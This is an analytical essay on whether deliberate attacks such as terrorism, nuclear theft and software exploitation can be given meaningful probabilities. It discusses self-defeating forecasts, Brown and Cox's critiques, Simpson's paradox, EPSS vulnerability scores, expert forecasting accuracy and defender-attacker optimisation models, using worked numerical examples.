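Economists faced the same problem long before anyone applied risk assessment to terrorism. Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that accurate economic forecasts were generally impossible, because people who hear a forecast may act in ways that falsify it (recounted in Perdomo, 2025, *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*). Grunberg and Modigliani replied in *The Predictability of Social Events* (1954) that a correct public forecast can exist even if everybody reacts to it. Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election polls that year.

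Their argument also applies to an attack. Suppose an official publishes an estimate e of the probability that somebody will attack a certain port this year, and the attackers become more cautious as e rises, so that the actual probability is

0.6 − 0.5e

If the official publishes 0.6, the actual probability drops to 0.3, so the estimate is too high. If he publishes 0.3, the attackers relax and the actual probability is 0.45, so the estimate is too low. But if he publishes 0.4, the actual probability is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the estimate is still correct after everyone has read it.

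Such a number exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the estimate produces only a small change in behaviour. If the official publishes 0, the actual probability is at least 0, and if he publishes 1, it is at most 1. So as he raises the estimate from 0 to 1, the actual probability starts at or above the estimate and ends at or below it. Since the actual probability never jumps, the two must be equal at some value, which mathematicians call a fixed point.

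The official still has to find the correct number to publish, and Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that the forecaster in Grunberg and Modigliani's model must know exactly how people react, including how much they believe him. If half of the port's potential attackers ignored official estimates, so that the actual probability was 0.6 − 0.25e, the correct number would be 0.48 instead of 0.4. Palacio-Vera can relax this requirement for large crowds that learn from their errors, such as drivers choosing between two routes, but that exception does not cover a few terrorist groups. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

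An official who does not know how the attacker will react could try to find the fixed point by trial and error. In the port example, he could publish 0.6, observe attacks at a rate of 0.3, publish 0.3, observe 0.45, and so on, and each error would be half the size of the last. But he would need decades of attacks on comparable ports to tell a rate of 0.3 from one of 0.45.

The argument doesn't apply to the attacker who picks the middle of the list, because his reaction isn't continuous. When two attacks swap places in the ranking, he switches completely from one to the other. The same can happen with a single probability. Suppose an attacker strikes the port whenever the published estimate is below 50 per cent, and otherwise stays at home because he expects extra guards. Every published estimate is then wrong, because an estimate below 50 per cent makes the attack certain and any other estimate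 prevents it.

Perdomo has shown that a forecaster can cope even with abrupt reactions like this one by choosing between forecasts at random. Against this attacker, the official could toss a coin each year and publish either 49.9 or 50 per cent. An attack follows every forecast of 49.9 and no forecast of 50, so attacks occur in about half of the years. As long as nobody separates the two figures when checking the record, the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that events occur about as often as forecast. But they don't help a port manager to tell the dangerous years from the safe ones. Perdomo also proves that forecasts can pass demanding tests of calibration and still explain none of the variation in what happens.

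His method also needs a lot of feedback. The forecaster learns by publishing forecasts and recording the outcomes, and needs roughly four times as many outcomes to halve the error. A hospital that predicts heart disease can collect thousands of outcomes, but there have been far fewer bioterrorist attacks to learn from.

A defender cares more about preventing an attack than about forecasting it correctly. In the port example, the official who publishes the accurate figure of 0.4 leaves the port with a 40 per cent chance of attack. If he published an estimate of 1 and the attackers believed him, the chance would fall to 10 per cent. The forecast would be badly wrong, but the port would be safer, at least until the attackers learned to discount his figures. Defeating itself may therefore be the whole purpose of a public warning, though it is a serious fault in an estimate that a defender uses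 to decide where to put the guards.

### When the attacker can learn more than the defender

Secrecy doesn't protect the defender in Brown and Cox's main example. An attacker has two plans but the resources to carry out only one. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 per cent chance of success and plan B 60 per cent. A successful attack would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can spend the whole budget on one target, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or divide it between the two, which cuts the deaths from either attack to 200,000. The attacker cares only about success, not the number of deaths, so the defences do not affect which plan he chooses.

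An analyst who knows only this much will predict plan B with certainty and recommend a heavy defence against it. The expected toll is then 0.6 × 100,000, or 60,000 deaths. If the defender divided the budget instead, the expected toll would be 120,000.

But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether plan B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that he learns it would, in which case he carries it out and succeeds. There is a 40 per cent chance that he learns it would fail. He then turns to plan A, which works 30 per cent of the time, so the overall probability of a successful attack by plan A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the defender has concentrated on B, the expected toll is

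0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

With a divided budget it is 0.72 × 200,000, or 144,000, so dividing the budget is now better. The expert's figures of 30 and 60 per cent were correct throughout.

If the attacker can investigate both plans, he gives up when neither would work. Brown and Cox assume that he chooses A when both would work. The table gives the expected deaths calculated from their figures.

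| What the attacker can investigate | Probability that he attempts A | Probability that he attempts B | Expected deaths, heavy defence of B | Expected deaths, light defence of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither plan | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Plan B only | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Both plans | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

The figure of 342,000 depends on the assumption that he prefers A when both plans would work. If he preferred B, the toll would again be 180,000. But if he can investigate only plan A, he carries it out whenever he finds that it would work and otherwise gambles on B. With a heavy defence of B, the expected toll is then 342,000 without any assumption about his preference.

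The attacker's research matters only if it can change his choice of plan. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker whose research is less conclusive. He might revise plan B's chance of success to 80 or 40 per cent, and plan A's to 35 or 25 per cent. Plan B is more likely to succeed in every case, so he always chooses it, and the analyst's original advice is correct.

#### Planning for the worst case

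A defender who does not know what the attacker can investigate cannot tell which row of the table applies. Brown and Cox use the term "uncertainty set" for the range of probabilities consistent with what the defender knows. (Their text lists the possible probabilities for plan A as 0.3, 0.4 or 1, but their worked cases give 0, 0.3 and 0.4.) They recommend that the defender choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss. That loss is 342,000 for a heavy defence of B, 612,000 for a heavy defence of A and 144,000 for a light defence of both, so the defender should divide the budget.

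This advice is sensible for a defender who has no idea what the attacker can find out, but it can lead to a much higher expected toll for one who has some idea. Suppose the defender is 95 per cent sure that the attacker can investigate neither plan, and thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he can investigate both. The expected toll is then about 74,000 with a heavy defence of B and about 121,000 with a light defence of both. The heavy defence of B has the lower expected toll as long as the defender is at least 77 per cent sure that the attacker can investigate neither plan.

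Under the worst-case rule, the defender must also decide which cases belong in the uncertainty set. Once a case is included, its probability no longer matters, so a far-fetched case can determine the whole decision. To leave such a case out, the defender has to judge it too unlikely to consider, which is a rough judgement of probability.

Brown and Cox also conclude from the example that the risk is lowest when the attacker can investigate both plans. This is true of the number of attempts, since only then is there a chance (28 per cent) that he gives up. But expected deaths are higher under both defences in the table than when he can investigate nothing, because the attempts he does make succeed. Their practical suggestion may still be sound. If a defender can convince attackers that he has already looked for the weaknesses they hope to find, they may decide the search isn't worth the trouble.

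### Success rates that conceal who attacked

Counting past attacks may not avoid these difficulties, even when a defender has many records. Brown and Cox imagine a defender with records of 2,111 attacks of two types. Type A succeeded in 505 of 1,100 attempts, or 46 per cent, and type B in 110 of 1,011, or 11 per cent. The defender can improve the defences against only one type, and A looks like the obvious choice.

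The attackers know that elite members carried out some of the attacks and ordinary members the rest, but the records do not include this.

| | Type A | Type B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B succeeds about twice as often as type A for both groups. Type A has the better overall record only because the elite attackers, who are much more likely to succeed with either type, nearly always chose it. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

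Suppose the defender strengthens its defences against A and all the attackers switch to B. The defender would expect, from the combined record, the proportion of successful attacks to fall from 29 per cent to 11 per cent. But if each group keeps its own success rate, the proportion rises to about 49 per cent.

Engineers can make the same mistake with pumps, for instance if a plant uses its best make of pump for the hardest jobs. But the engineers decide which pump does which job, whereas in the example the attackers decide who carries out which attack, and they change the assignment in response to the defence. A large sample does not help, because it accurately records an arrangement that the defender's own decision will end.

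The prediction that successes would roughly double is much less secure than Brown and Cox suggest, and for a similar reason. Elite attackers tried type B only 11 times. If it worked 91 per cent of the time, it is odd that they made 1,000 attempts at type A, which worked half as often. Perhaps a successful type A attack does more damage, or perhaps good opportunities for type B are rare and the elite took only the easiest. In the second case, the next thousand type B attempts would succeed far less often than the first 11. Splitting the attackers into two groups removes one hidden difference, but there may be others.

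### Cox's criticism of the risk formula

The same difficulties affect the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula. Cox (2008) had already argued in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that analysts who use the formula can misdirect money meant for protecting American infrastructure.

One of his objections is that the formula does not adjust for correlations among its terms. Suppose guards protect one depot half the time. An attack has a 10 per cent chance of success when they are on duty and a 90 per cent chance when they are not, or 50 per cent on average. A second depot has the same weak fence every night, and an attack there has a 60 per cent chance of success. If each depot has a 2 per cent chance of being attacked in a year, and a successful attack on either would kill 500 people, the formula gives 5 expected deaths at the first depot and 6 at the second.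 But an attacker who watches the first depot will come when the guards are away. The true figure for that depot is 0.02 × 0.9 × 500, or 9 expected deaths, which reverses the ranking.

The formula is still correct in a sense, because it uses the probability that an attack succeeds given that somebody attempts it, which is 90 per cent at the first depot. The analyst's mistake was to use 50 per cent, the average over all nights. However, a tester who staged mock attacks on randomly chosen nights would measure that same average. To get the right number, the analyst has to know how the attacker decides when to strike, and the formula has no term for that.

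Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until his chance of success is high enough. Suppose that chance varies from night to night and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent. An attacker who strikes as soon as it reaches 50 per cent will wait two nights on average and succeed three times in four. One who holds out for 90 per cent will wait ten nights on average and succeed 19 times in 20. The guards and fences are the same in both cases, so the site's "vulnerability" depends partly on how long the attacker is willing to wait.

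Cox also objected that the risks the formula gives for separate targets do not add up to the total risk. Suppose two substations supply a city and either can carry the full load alone. Losing one causes no blackout, so an analyst who scores them separately will find hardly any risk at either and hardly any in total, although an attacker who destroyed both would black out the city. Brown and Cox later made the same objection to assessments of the power grid, where it matters whether an attack would cut off the supply, not whether somebody attacks a particular substation.

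Another objection is that ranking sites by risk can misdirect a budget. A site with 10 expected deaths a year ranks above one with 4, but if a million dollars would save one life a year at the first and three at the second, the money should go to the second. An analyst can partly meet this objection by calculating the risk at each site with and without the improvement, but the result is only as accurate as the assumption about where the attacker goes next. Cox therefore preferred models in which the defender first works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses one.

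### How much the examples prove

Ezell and his colleague Andrew Collins replied to Brown and Cox in a letter. They said that intelligence analysts obviously do consider what terrorists know when they estimate the probability of an attack, and that toy examples did not prove that the proposed methods would work on the scale of a real assessment. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. They added that analysts cannot consider knowledge they do not have.

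The answer about toy examples is correct but limited. If someone claims that attackers and pumps raise the same problems for a person estimating probabilities, an invented attacker who reads the estimate is enough to refute that. But Ezell and his colleagues had also made a weaker claim, that expected losses are a useful first indicator of risk, and a method can be useful even if it fails in some cases. Judging that claim requires knowing how often real attackers resemble the invented ones, which the examples cannot show. Brown and Cox fairly responded that nobody had shown the formula to do better than chance either.

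Their other answer is too strong. They wrote that analysts cannot produce valid probabilities for actions that depend on knowledge the analysts lack, but their own example contains such probabilities. When the attacker can investigate plan B, he will know whether it works and the defender won't. The defender can still correctly calculate a 60 per cent chance of an attack by plan B and a 40 per cent chance of one by plan A. The defender has to know what the attacker can find out to do this, but not what he finds.

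The other examples can also be solved with probabilities. A defender who knows that the attacker always picks the middle of the list can privately predict the attack with certainty. A defender who knows the proportions of elite and ordinary attackers can calculate the two success rates separately. Even when Brown and Cox apply the worst-case rule, they take the 30 and 60 per cent chances of success as given. In their original paper, they expressly allowed that an analyst might use a decision tree or a game tree to model what the attacker could learn. They objected to analysts who skip this step and assign a probability from their own information.

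So the examples count against using a fixed probability that the defender bases only on his own knowledge and applies unchanged to different defences, roughly as DHS did in 2006. They are consistent with deliberate attacks having probabilities that a defender can sometimes estimate. But they show that the estimate is harder to make, because the analyst has to assess the attacker's sources of information as well as his aims. An intelligence service may sometimes be able to do this. For instance, it might know that a group has recruited a clerk at the port, without knowing what the clerk has told them.

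## Where hostile acts do show stable frequencies

Records of real attacks show more reliably than Brown and Cox's invented examples how often attackers upset a defender's estimates. Some kinds of hostile act follow fairly regular patterns, even though each one is deliberate.

### The death tolls of terrorist attacks

The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed 2,749 people in New York, according to a database of terrorism covering 1968 to 2007. The next deadliest attack in the database, a set of truck bombs in Sinjar, Iraq, in 2007, killed about 500. In *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, Clauset and Woodard (2013) asked whether the rest of the record should have led people to expect an attack on the scale of 9/11.

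The database contains 13,274 deadly attacks, and more than nine in ten of them killed fewer than ten people. Among the others, the numbers fall off in a regular way as the death toll rises. One curve that fits them is a power law, in which the proportion of these attacks that kill at least x people is

(x ÷ 10)^−1.4

By this formula, attacks that kill at least 100 people are about 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least ten, and attacks that kill at least 1,000 are 25 times rarer again. About 1 in 2,600 of the attacks that kill at least ten would kill 2,749 or more. Since 994 attacks killed at least ten people, the expected number of attacks on the scale of 9/11 is 994 ÷ 2,600, or 0.38. The chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.38, or about 32 per cent.

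This calculation treats the exponent as exact. To allow for error, Clauset and Woodard used the bootstrap. After removing the New York attack from the records, they drew a new set of attacks at random from the rest, allowing the same attack to come up more than once. They fitted the curve to this new set and calculated the chance of an attack that killed at least 2,749 people. They repeated this 10,000 times and averaged the results. They also tried two other curves, which drop faster at the highest death tolls.

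| Curve | Chance of at least one attack on the scale of 9/11, 1968–2007 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Power law, with its starting point estimated from the data | 35% | 18–67% |
| Power law, starting at ten deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |

The often-quoted range of 11 to 35 per cent covers only the best estimates from the different curves. The intervals around them run from 6 to 67 per cent, and the curves all fit the records about equally well, so the records cannot be used to tell which is right. Clauset and Woodard's main conclusion, that 9/11 was within the range expected from the record, still holds because every estimate is far above their 1 per cent threshold for a statistical fluke.

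Other choices of data widen the range further. Using a database that defines terrorism more broadly gave an estimate of 53 per cent, with an interval from 12 to 85. For attacks in economically developed countries, Clauset and Woodard got 3 per cent when they fitted the curve to all deadly attacks and 23 per cent when they used only those with at least ten deaths. This is an example of the reference class problem, and it matters here because 9/11 took place in a developed country.

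#### Whether the process stays the same

The method treats death tolls as independent draws from a process that does not change. Paddock (2013), in an *Editorial* for the journal that published the paper, reports that other statisticians questioned this assumption. Clauset and Woodard conceded that it is unlikely to hold over the long term, but thought it justified for worldwide figures over the 40 years they studied.

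The records support both sides, because the mix of small and large attacks was fairly stable while the number of attacks was not. The pattern of death tolls lasted for 40 years, even as suicide attacks spread and many terrorist organisations disappeared. From 1998 to 2007, the share of deadly attacks that killed at least ten people stayed at roughly 8 per cent. But the number of deadly attacks rose from 180 in 1999 to 3,555 in 2006, largely because of the conflicts in Iraq and Afghanistan.

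The chance of a very large terrorist attack depends on how many attacks occur. For the decade from 2012 to 2021, Clauset and Woodard put the chance of another attack on the scale of 9/11 at 4 to 12 per cent if there were 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 per cent if there were 2,000, and 64 to 94 per cent if there were 10,000. To choose among these estimates, an official would have had to predict how several wars would go.

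One decade could not show which curve was right either. With 2,000 attacks a year, the power law gives a 46 per cent chance of a catastrophe within the decade, and the log-normal curve gives 19 per cent. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the log-normal curve by only 1.5 to 1, and a decade with one would favour the power law by 2.4 to 1.

The estimates also depend on past defences, because the database records only the attacks that police and soldiers failed to stop. An insurer who covers losses around the world could use them to set premiums, but they would not help an airport manager decide whether to buy scanners, because they do not show where the next attack will come or how scanners would affect it.

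### Software vulnerabilities

Attackers often break into computers through vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software. More than 318,000 have been published, and few organisations can promptly repair every flaw in their systems. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), from an association of computer security teams called FIRST, helps them choose which to repair first. Every day it gives each published vulnerability a new score, which estimates the probability that somebody will exploit it in the next 30 days.

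According to *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), the inputs include the software's vendor, the age of the flaw, keywords in its description, online mentions of it and whether anyone has published code that exploits it. A machine-learning model finds the combinations of these features that have preceded attacks. The developers report in *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (2023) that they trained the third version on 6.4 million observed exploitation attempts. Users see both the probability and a percentile that ranks each vulnerability against the others.

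Many organisations instead repair every vulnerability above a certain severity, usually 7 out of 10 on a standard scale. Empirical Security, the company behind the EPSS model, compared the two approaches in *Introducing EPSS v4* (March 2025). The severity rule selects 51 per cent of all vulnerabilities and catches about 75 per cent of those that attackers use in the next 30 days, but attackers use only about 6 per cent of the vulnerabilities it selects. A team that follows EPSS can catch roughly the same proportion by repairing only 6 per cent of all vulnerabilities, and attackers go on to use 47 per cent of those.

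The fifth version followed in June 2026. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports a score of 0.633 on a measure of how well the model ranks the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit above the rest. The previous version scored 0.514 on the same data, a random guess would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1. The scores come from the developer and cover a single day in May 2026. They don't measure the accuracy of the probabilities, which Empirical Security says it has also improved.

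Independent results for EPSS look less impressive. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* examined vulnerabilities on the US government's list of those known to be exploited. Before they were listed, fewer than 20 per cent had ever scored above 0.5, and 22 per cent had no score. However, a low score for a flaw that attackers later use is not necessarily a mistake. If attackers use 100 out of 1,000 flaws that each have a score of 0.1, the scores were accurate. *Ties at the Top* (2026) adds that the date of listing is not the date on which exploitation began, and that a flaw missing from the list may still have been exploited, so the list is an imperfect test of a 30-day forecast. The missing scores are a more serious problem for defenders, because EPSS covers only published vulnerabilities and a capable attacker may use one that nobody else has found.

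Attackers can download the scores, but they do not seem to avoid high-scoring flaws enough to defeat the model. The third version lost only a little accuracy in two years and still easily outperformed the second. It would soon have failed if attackers behaved like Brown and Cox's attacker, who picks whatever the defender's experts rank in the middle. Publishing a forecast probably does not make a popular flaw much less profitable, because many organisations are slow to repair their software and a criminal who already has working code for one flaw gains little by writing new code for another. The developers can also retrain the model when attackers' habits change, though they may have to do so more often if AI tools help attackers write exploits faster.

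An EPSS score is a probability that somebody will use the flaw somewhere. It does not account for any organisation's defences, so a hospital cannot read it as its own chance of being attacked.

### Forecasts by experts

Experts can also make forecasts of deliberate acts for which nobody has a long series of records. Brown and Cox doubted that they do it well, and cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock's 2005 study of political experts as evidence that they do about as well as chance. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, give a slightly more favourable summary of that study. They report that the experts did better than undergraduates and that the best experts' forecasts explained about 20 per cent of the variation in outcomes, but that good statistical models easily beat them all.

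Later forecasting tournaments, funded by a US intelligence research agency, produced better results. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events over two years. The same people tended to do well throughout, which would be unlikely if the results were mostly luck. The best forecasters had greater cognitive ability, more political knowledge and more open minds. Training in probability and working in teams that shared information also helped.

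#### Calibration and discrimination

Mandel and Barnes studied forecasts that 15 intelligence analysts made while covering the Middle East and Africa for the Canadian government between 2005 and 2011. The analysts' managers reviewed the forecasts, and internal copies of the reports included a numerical probability for each one. One forecast was a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war in the next six months. Experts from outside the analysts' division later determined what had happened, and 1,514 forecasts had clear outcomes.

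Such forecasts can be judged on calibration and discrimination. If they are well calibrated, events given a probability of 75 per cent happen about 75 per cent of the time. Discrimination is how well a forecaster separates the events that will happen from those that won't. A forecaster who knows that 40 per cent of the events on a list will happen, and gives each a probability of 40 per cent, is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination.

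Both contribute to the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't). A forecast of 0.9 for an event that happens scores 0.01, and the same forecast for one that doesn't happen scores 0.81, so lower scores are better. The analysts' average breaks down as follows:

Brier score = variation in outcomes − discrimination + miscalibration

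0.074 = 0.240 − 0.182 + 0.016

A forecaster who gave the overall rate of occurrence every time would have scored 0.240. The analysts' discrimination removed 0.182 of that, or 76 per cent, compared with about 20 per cent for the best experts in Tetlock's study. In 94 per cent of cases, the analysts' forecasts were on the correct side of an even chance. Their calibration error was about 13 percentage points, mostly because they were too cautious and gave probabilities too close to 50 per cent.

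The comparison with Tetlock is not quite fair, because the two groups answered different questions and the analysts' questions may have been easier. Mandel and Barnes also left out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were ambiguous. When they included these as partial or unknown outcomes, the Brier score rose only to 0.090. In a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, they examined forecasts expressed in words such as "likely" and again found very good calibration and discrimination. They found no evidence that the analysts had done well mainly because the topics were easy.

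These results are good evidence that informed people can assign useful probabilities to the choices of governments and armed groups, but they do not show that the same people could estimate the chance of a catastrophic attack. The analysts' scale had no value between 0 and 10 per cent, where most such estimates would fall. Mandel and Barnes looked for a formula to correct the analysts' caution, and the one that worked best changed a forecast of 10 per cent to about 1 per cent.

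A tenfold change in a small probability hardly affects the Brier score. If the event doesn't happen, a forecast of 10 per cent scores 0.01 and a forecast of 1 per cent scores 0.0001, both excellent. But if an attack would kill 100,000 people, the first forecast implies 10,000 expected deaths and the second 1,000. A forecaster with an outstanding record can therefore still be wrong by a factor of ten about the probability used in the threat-vulnerability-consequence formula.

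### Nuclear war and nuclear terrorism

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) is the first part of a study that Congress requested. The committee accepted that analysts can readily estimate future risks from past frequencies in natural and engineered systems with reliable data. But it found very little direct evidence about nuclear war and nuclear terrorism, and concluded that analysts often have only experts' judgements to rely on. The committee was unsure how useful an overall estimate would be for policy.

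The National Academies contrast possible black markets in nuclear material with the trade in illegal drugs. Drug markets involve thousands of transactions over many years, so both criminals and police can learn what works. Sellers who really have material for a bomb are rare, and so are genuine buyers.

Records exist for some parts of the problem. Trusted employees carried out or helped with every theft of highly enriched uranium or plutonium that investigators can explain. This isn't enough to calculate an annual probability of theft, because the cases are few and others may be undiscovered, but it is a good reason for guards to watch the staff as well as the fence. Engineers can also test how often a detector at a border crossing picks up a given amount of radiation. The committee thought that risk analysis could help with specific questions like this, and that decision makers may find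 comparisons between risks more useful than absolute figures.

In the second part of the study, the National Academies (2024) recommended Bayesian methods where frequencies are lacking. An analyst starts with a probability based on expert opinion, models or similar situations, and revises it as evidence arrives. This allows analysts to use weak evidence consistently, but if almost no evidence arrives, the final figure will stay close to the starting probability. DHS, which the National Academies had criticised in 2008 for its use of event trees, told the new committee that it still used probabilistic risk assessment among other methods, and that its choice depended on the request.

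### When frequencies hold

When there are many attackers, the total number of attacks can be steady even if nobody can predict what any one attacker will do. Suppose that each of 10,000 criminals independently has a 1 per cent chance of attempting a certain crime in a given month. The expected number of attempts is 100, and the actual number will be between 80 and 120 in about 95 months out of 100. Clauset and Woodard suggest that terrorist attacks across the world average out in a similar way, as births do, although each attack depends on local circumstances.

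The averaging fails when many attackers respond to the same event, as they did in Iraq and Afghanistan. Repeated trials can mislead for the same reason. A developer who tests an AI system for deception thousands of times is still testing only one actor, and a single change in circumstances could affect every copy of the system at once.

Frequency estimates also work only if attackers change their behaviour more slowly than analysts can measure it. EPSS receives evidence of about 12,000 exploited vulnerabilities every month, and its accuracy declines over years. Its developers can detect within weeks that the model has gone wrong. Clauset and Woodard needed 40 years of data on terrorist attacks to estimate the chance of one very large attack, and terrorists' methods changed a great deal in that time.

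When attacks are rare, even a long record provides little feedback. Suppose one official thinks a power station has a 2 per cent chance of being attacked each year, and another thinks the chance is 0.2 per cent. If the first is right, there is a 36 per cent chance that 50 years will pass without an attack. If the second is right, the chance is about 90 per cent. Fifty years without an attack would therefore favour the second estimate by only 2.5 to 1, although the two estimates differ by a factor of ten.

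Totals are also easier to predict than attacks on a particular target. If one company repairs a flaw, its own chance of being attacked may fall sharply, but criminals may use the same flaw against another company, leaving the worldwide count almost unchanged. A defender who wants to protect one site has to know where deterred attackers will go next, which is unnecessary for predicting the total.

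A single, rare, catastrophic attack lacks most of these conditions. Few groups could carry it out, few or none have tried, and years of waiting provide almost no feedback. Officials also usually want to know about a particular weapon or target. Only the condition of slow adaptation might hold, since bioterrorists, for example, may find it hard to switch agents. But slow adaptation does not help an analyst who has no earlier attacks to count.

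The remaining option is to extrapolate from smaller attacks, as Clauset and Woodard did. This is reasonable if the same processes produce both small and large attacks, which they consider likely for attacks on the scale of 9/11. That is less plausible for nuclear or biological weapons, which require materials and skills that a truck bomb does not. When Clauset and Woodard separated the attacks by type of weapon, they put the chance of a chemical or biological attack on the scale of 9/11 at 2.3 per cent over the 40 years, with a 90 per cent interval from 0 to 8.5 per cent.

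## Deriving attack probabilities from the attacker's goals

An analyst who has no earlier attacks to count can try to infer an attacker's actions from his goals. The committee that reviewed the 2006 bioterrorism assessment recommended this approach and attached three models to its report as alternatives to the event tree. Statisticians soon added a fourth method, adversarial risk analysis, for a defender who is unsure of the attacker's goals.

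### Decision trees

The simplest model keeps most of the government's event tree, with four changes listed by the National Academies. For each decision the terrorist makes, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with a rule that the terrorist chooses the option with the highest expected damage. Random events get a single probability instead of a range. The analyst also drops the stages for how often attacks begin and whether the attacker strikes again, and replaces the complicated casualty models with a simple one. American countermeasures remain in the tree as chance events because it represents the point of view of the attacker, who cannot be sure of them.

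Analysts solve such a tree backwards. Suppose an attacker first chooses which of two agents to grow, then either obtains it or fails, and finally chooses where to release it.

| Agent | Chance of obtaining it | Deaths if released indoors | Deaths if released outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| B | 90% | 900 | 1,200 |

The analyst starts with the attacker's last decision, which is how to release the agent. An attacker with agent A will release it indoors, and one with agent B will release it outdoors. Multiplying the expected deaths from each release by the chance of obtaining the agent gives 1,500 for A and 1,080 for B, so the attacker sets out to grow A.

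Now suppose the government installs air filters that cut the deaths from any indoor release by two thirds. Agent A then does more damage outdoors than indoors, but its expected toll is only 1,000, so the attacker grows B instead. The filters change the attacker's choice at the first step of the plot, even though they protect only against the last. The expected toll falls to 1,080, not to the 500 it would reach if the attacker's choices stayed the same.

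With the same casualty figures, an event tree never gives a higher expected toll than a decision tree, because the event tree averages over the attacker's options while the decision tree takes the worst of them. In *Intelligent Adversary Risk Analysis*, Parnell, Smith and Moxley (2009) built a fuller model on this principle, in which the defender acts both before and after the attack, and applied it to a bioterrorism problem with invented data.

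Because the attacker is assumed always to take the worst option, a small change in the inputs can reverse the answer. After the filters are installed, the tree assigns agent B a probability of 1, although B's margin over A is only 8 per cent. If the chance of obtaining A were 55 per cent instead of 50, A would have a probability of 1, and nobody knows such figures to within five percentage points.

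The tree also leaves out any attack the analyst has not thought of. The National Academies suggested checking for these gaps with red teaming, in which people who have studied a terrorist group's methods and beliefs play its members and try to defeat a team of defenders. This is a fairly cheap way to find missing attacks, but an official can't decide which defence to buy from the results alone.

### Investing before the attacker chooses

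The second model puts the defender's spending at the centre. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, describe three moves. The defender invests in some combination of defences, the attacker sees the investment and chooses an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever the investment has made available, such as a stock of vaccine. Brown, who later wrote the critique of risk assessment with Cox, and his colleagues express this as

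min over d, max over x, min over y of Σₐ xₐ × [damage(d, a) − Σₘ yₘ × mitigation(d, a, m)]

Here d is the defence, xₐ is the probability that the attacker chooses attack a, and yₘ is the share of the clean-up effort that goes to measure m. The formula alternates between minimum and maximum because the defender wants the total to be small and the attacker wants it to be large. The defender looks for the investment that makes the worst attack, after the best clean-up, as mild as possible.

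Their invented example has three possible investments, costing 2, 3 and 5 units. With a budget of 3, the best choice is the second investment, which leaves the following damage:

| Attack | Damage before clean-up | Reduction from measure 1 | Reduction from measure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0 |

If the defender puts all the effort into measure 2, attack 3 still does 7 units of damage, and if it all goes into measure 1, attack 2 does 7. An even split limits the damage from either attack to 6.5, the best the defender can do. The attacker chooses attacks 2 and 3 with probability 0.5 each. If he always chose attack 2, the defender would put all the effort into measure 2 and limit the damage to 6.

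The model produces attack probabilities that nobody had to supply, but they depend on the questionable assumption that the defender has to divide the clean-up effort without knowing which attack has taken place. Brown and colleagues call the model conservative for this reason. Suppose health officials could tell attack 2 from attack 3 before they acted, as they often could with two different diseases. They would use the right measure each time, and the damage would be 6 whichever attack occurred. The attacker would then have no reason to prefer any of the three attacks, and the model would not give them definite probabilities.

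A computer can solve much larger versions by proposing a defence, finding the attack that does the most damage against it, looking for a defence that copes with every attack found so far, and repeating. In the example, with enough money for any option, it starts from no defence and finds an attack that does 10 units of damage. It then tries a combination costing 8 units, against which the worst attack does 5. In the third round it finds a combination costing 5 units that holds the damage to 3.5, and it can prove that no other defence does better. The cheaper combination allows less damage than the more expensive one, which a ranking of attacks by risk would not have revealed.

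The model needs an estimate of the damage for every pair of defence and attack. Brown and colleagues would also ask experts what resources each side has and how fast each activity would use them up, then use the model to calculate the probabilities. They note that the experts consulted for the 2006 assessment had explained their probabilities in terms of resources anyway. Answers about resources are easier to check than the probability that a group will choose anthrax, because intelligence officers can sometimes find out whether the group has a microbiologist.

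To keep the problem solvable, Brown and colleagues merge the assessment's 18 stages into one decision by the attacker and one response by the defender. This does little harm when the order of two steps hardly matters. For example, a roadblock stops a truck whatever pathogen it is carrying. But if the model ignores the order in which an attacker releases a pathogen and doctors hand out the vaccine, it can make the defender commit the vaccine too early and overestimate the damage.

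The probabilities must add up to 1 across the attacks on the list, so they show which attack the attacker would choose if he attacked, not whether he will attack. The 3.5 units are a ceiling on the damage from one attack. If his aim is something other than damage, he will do less harm than the model predicts, as the National Academies point out, but the defender will also be wrong about where he will strike.

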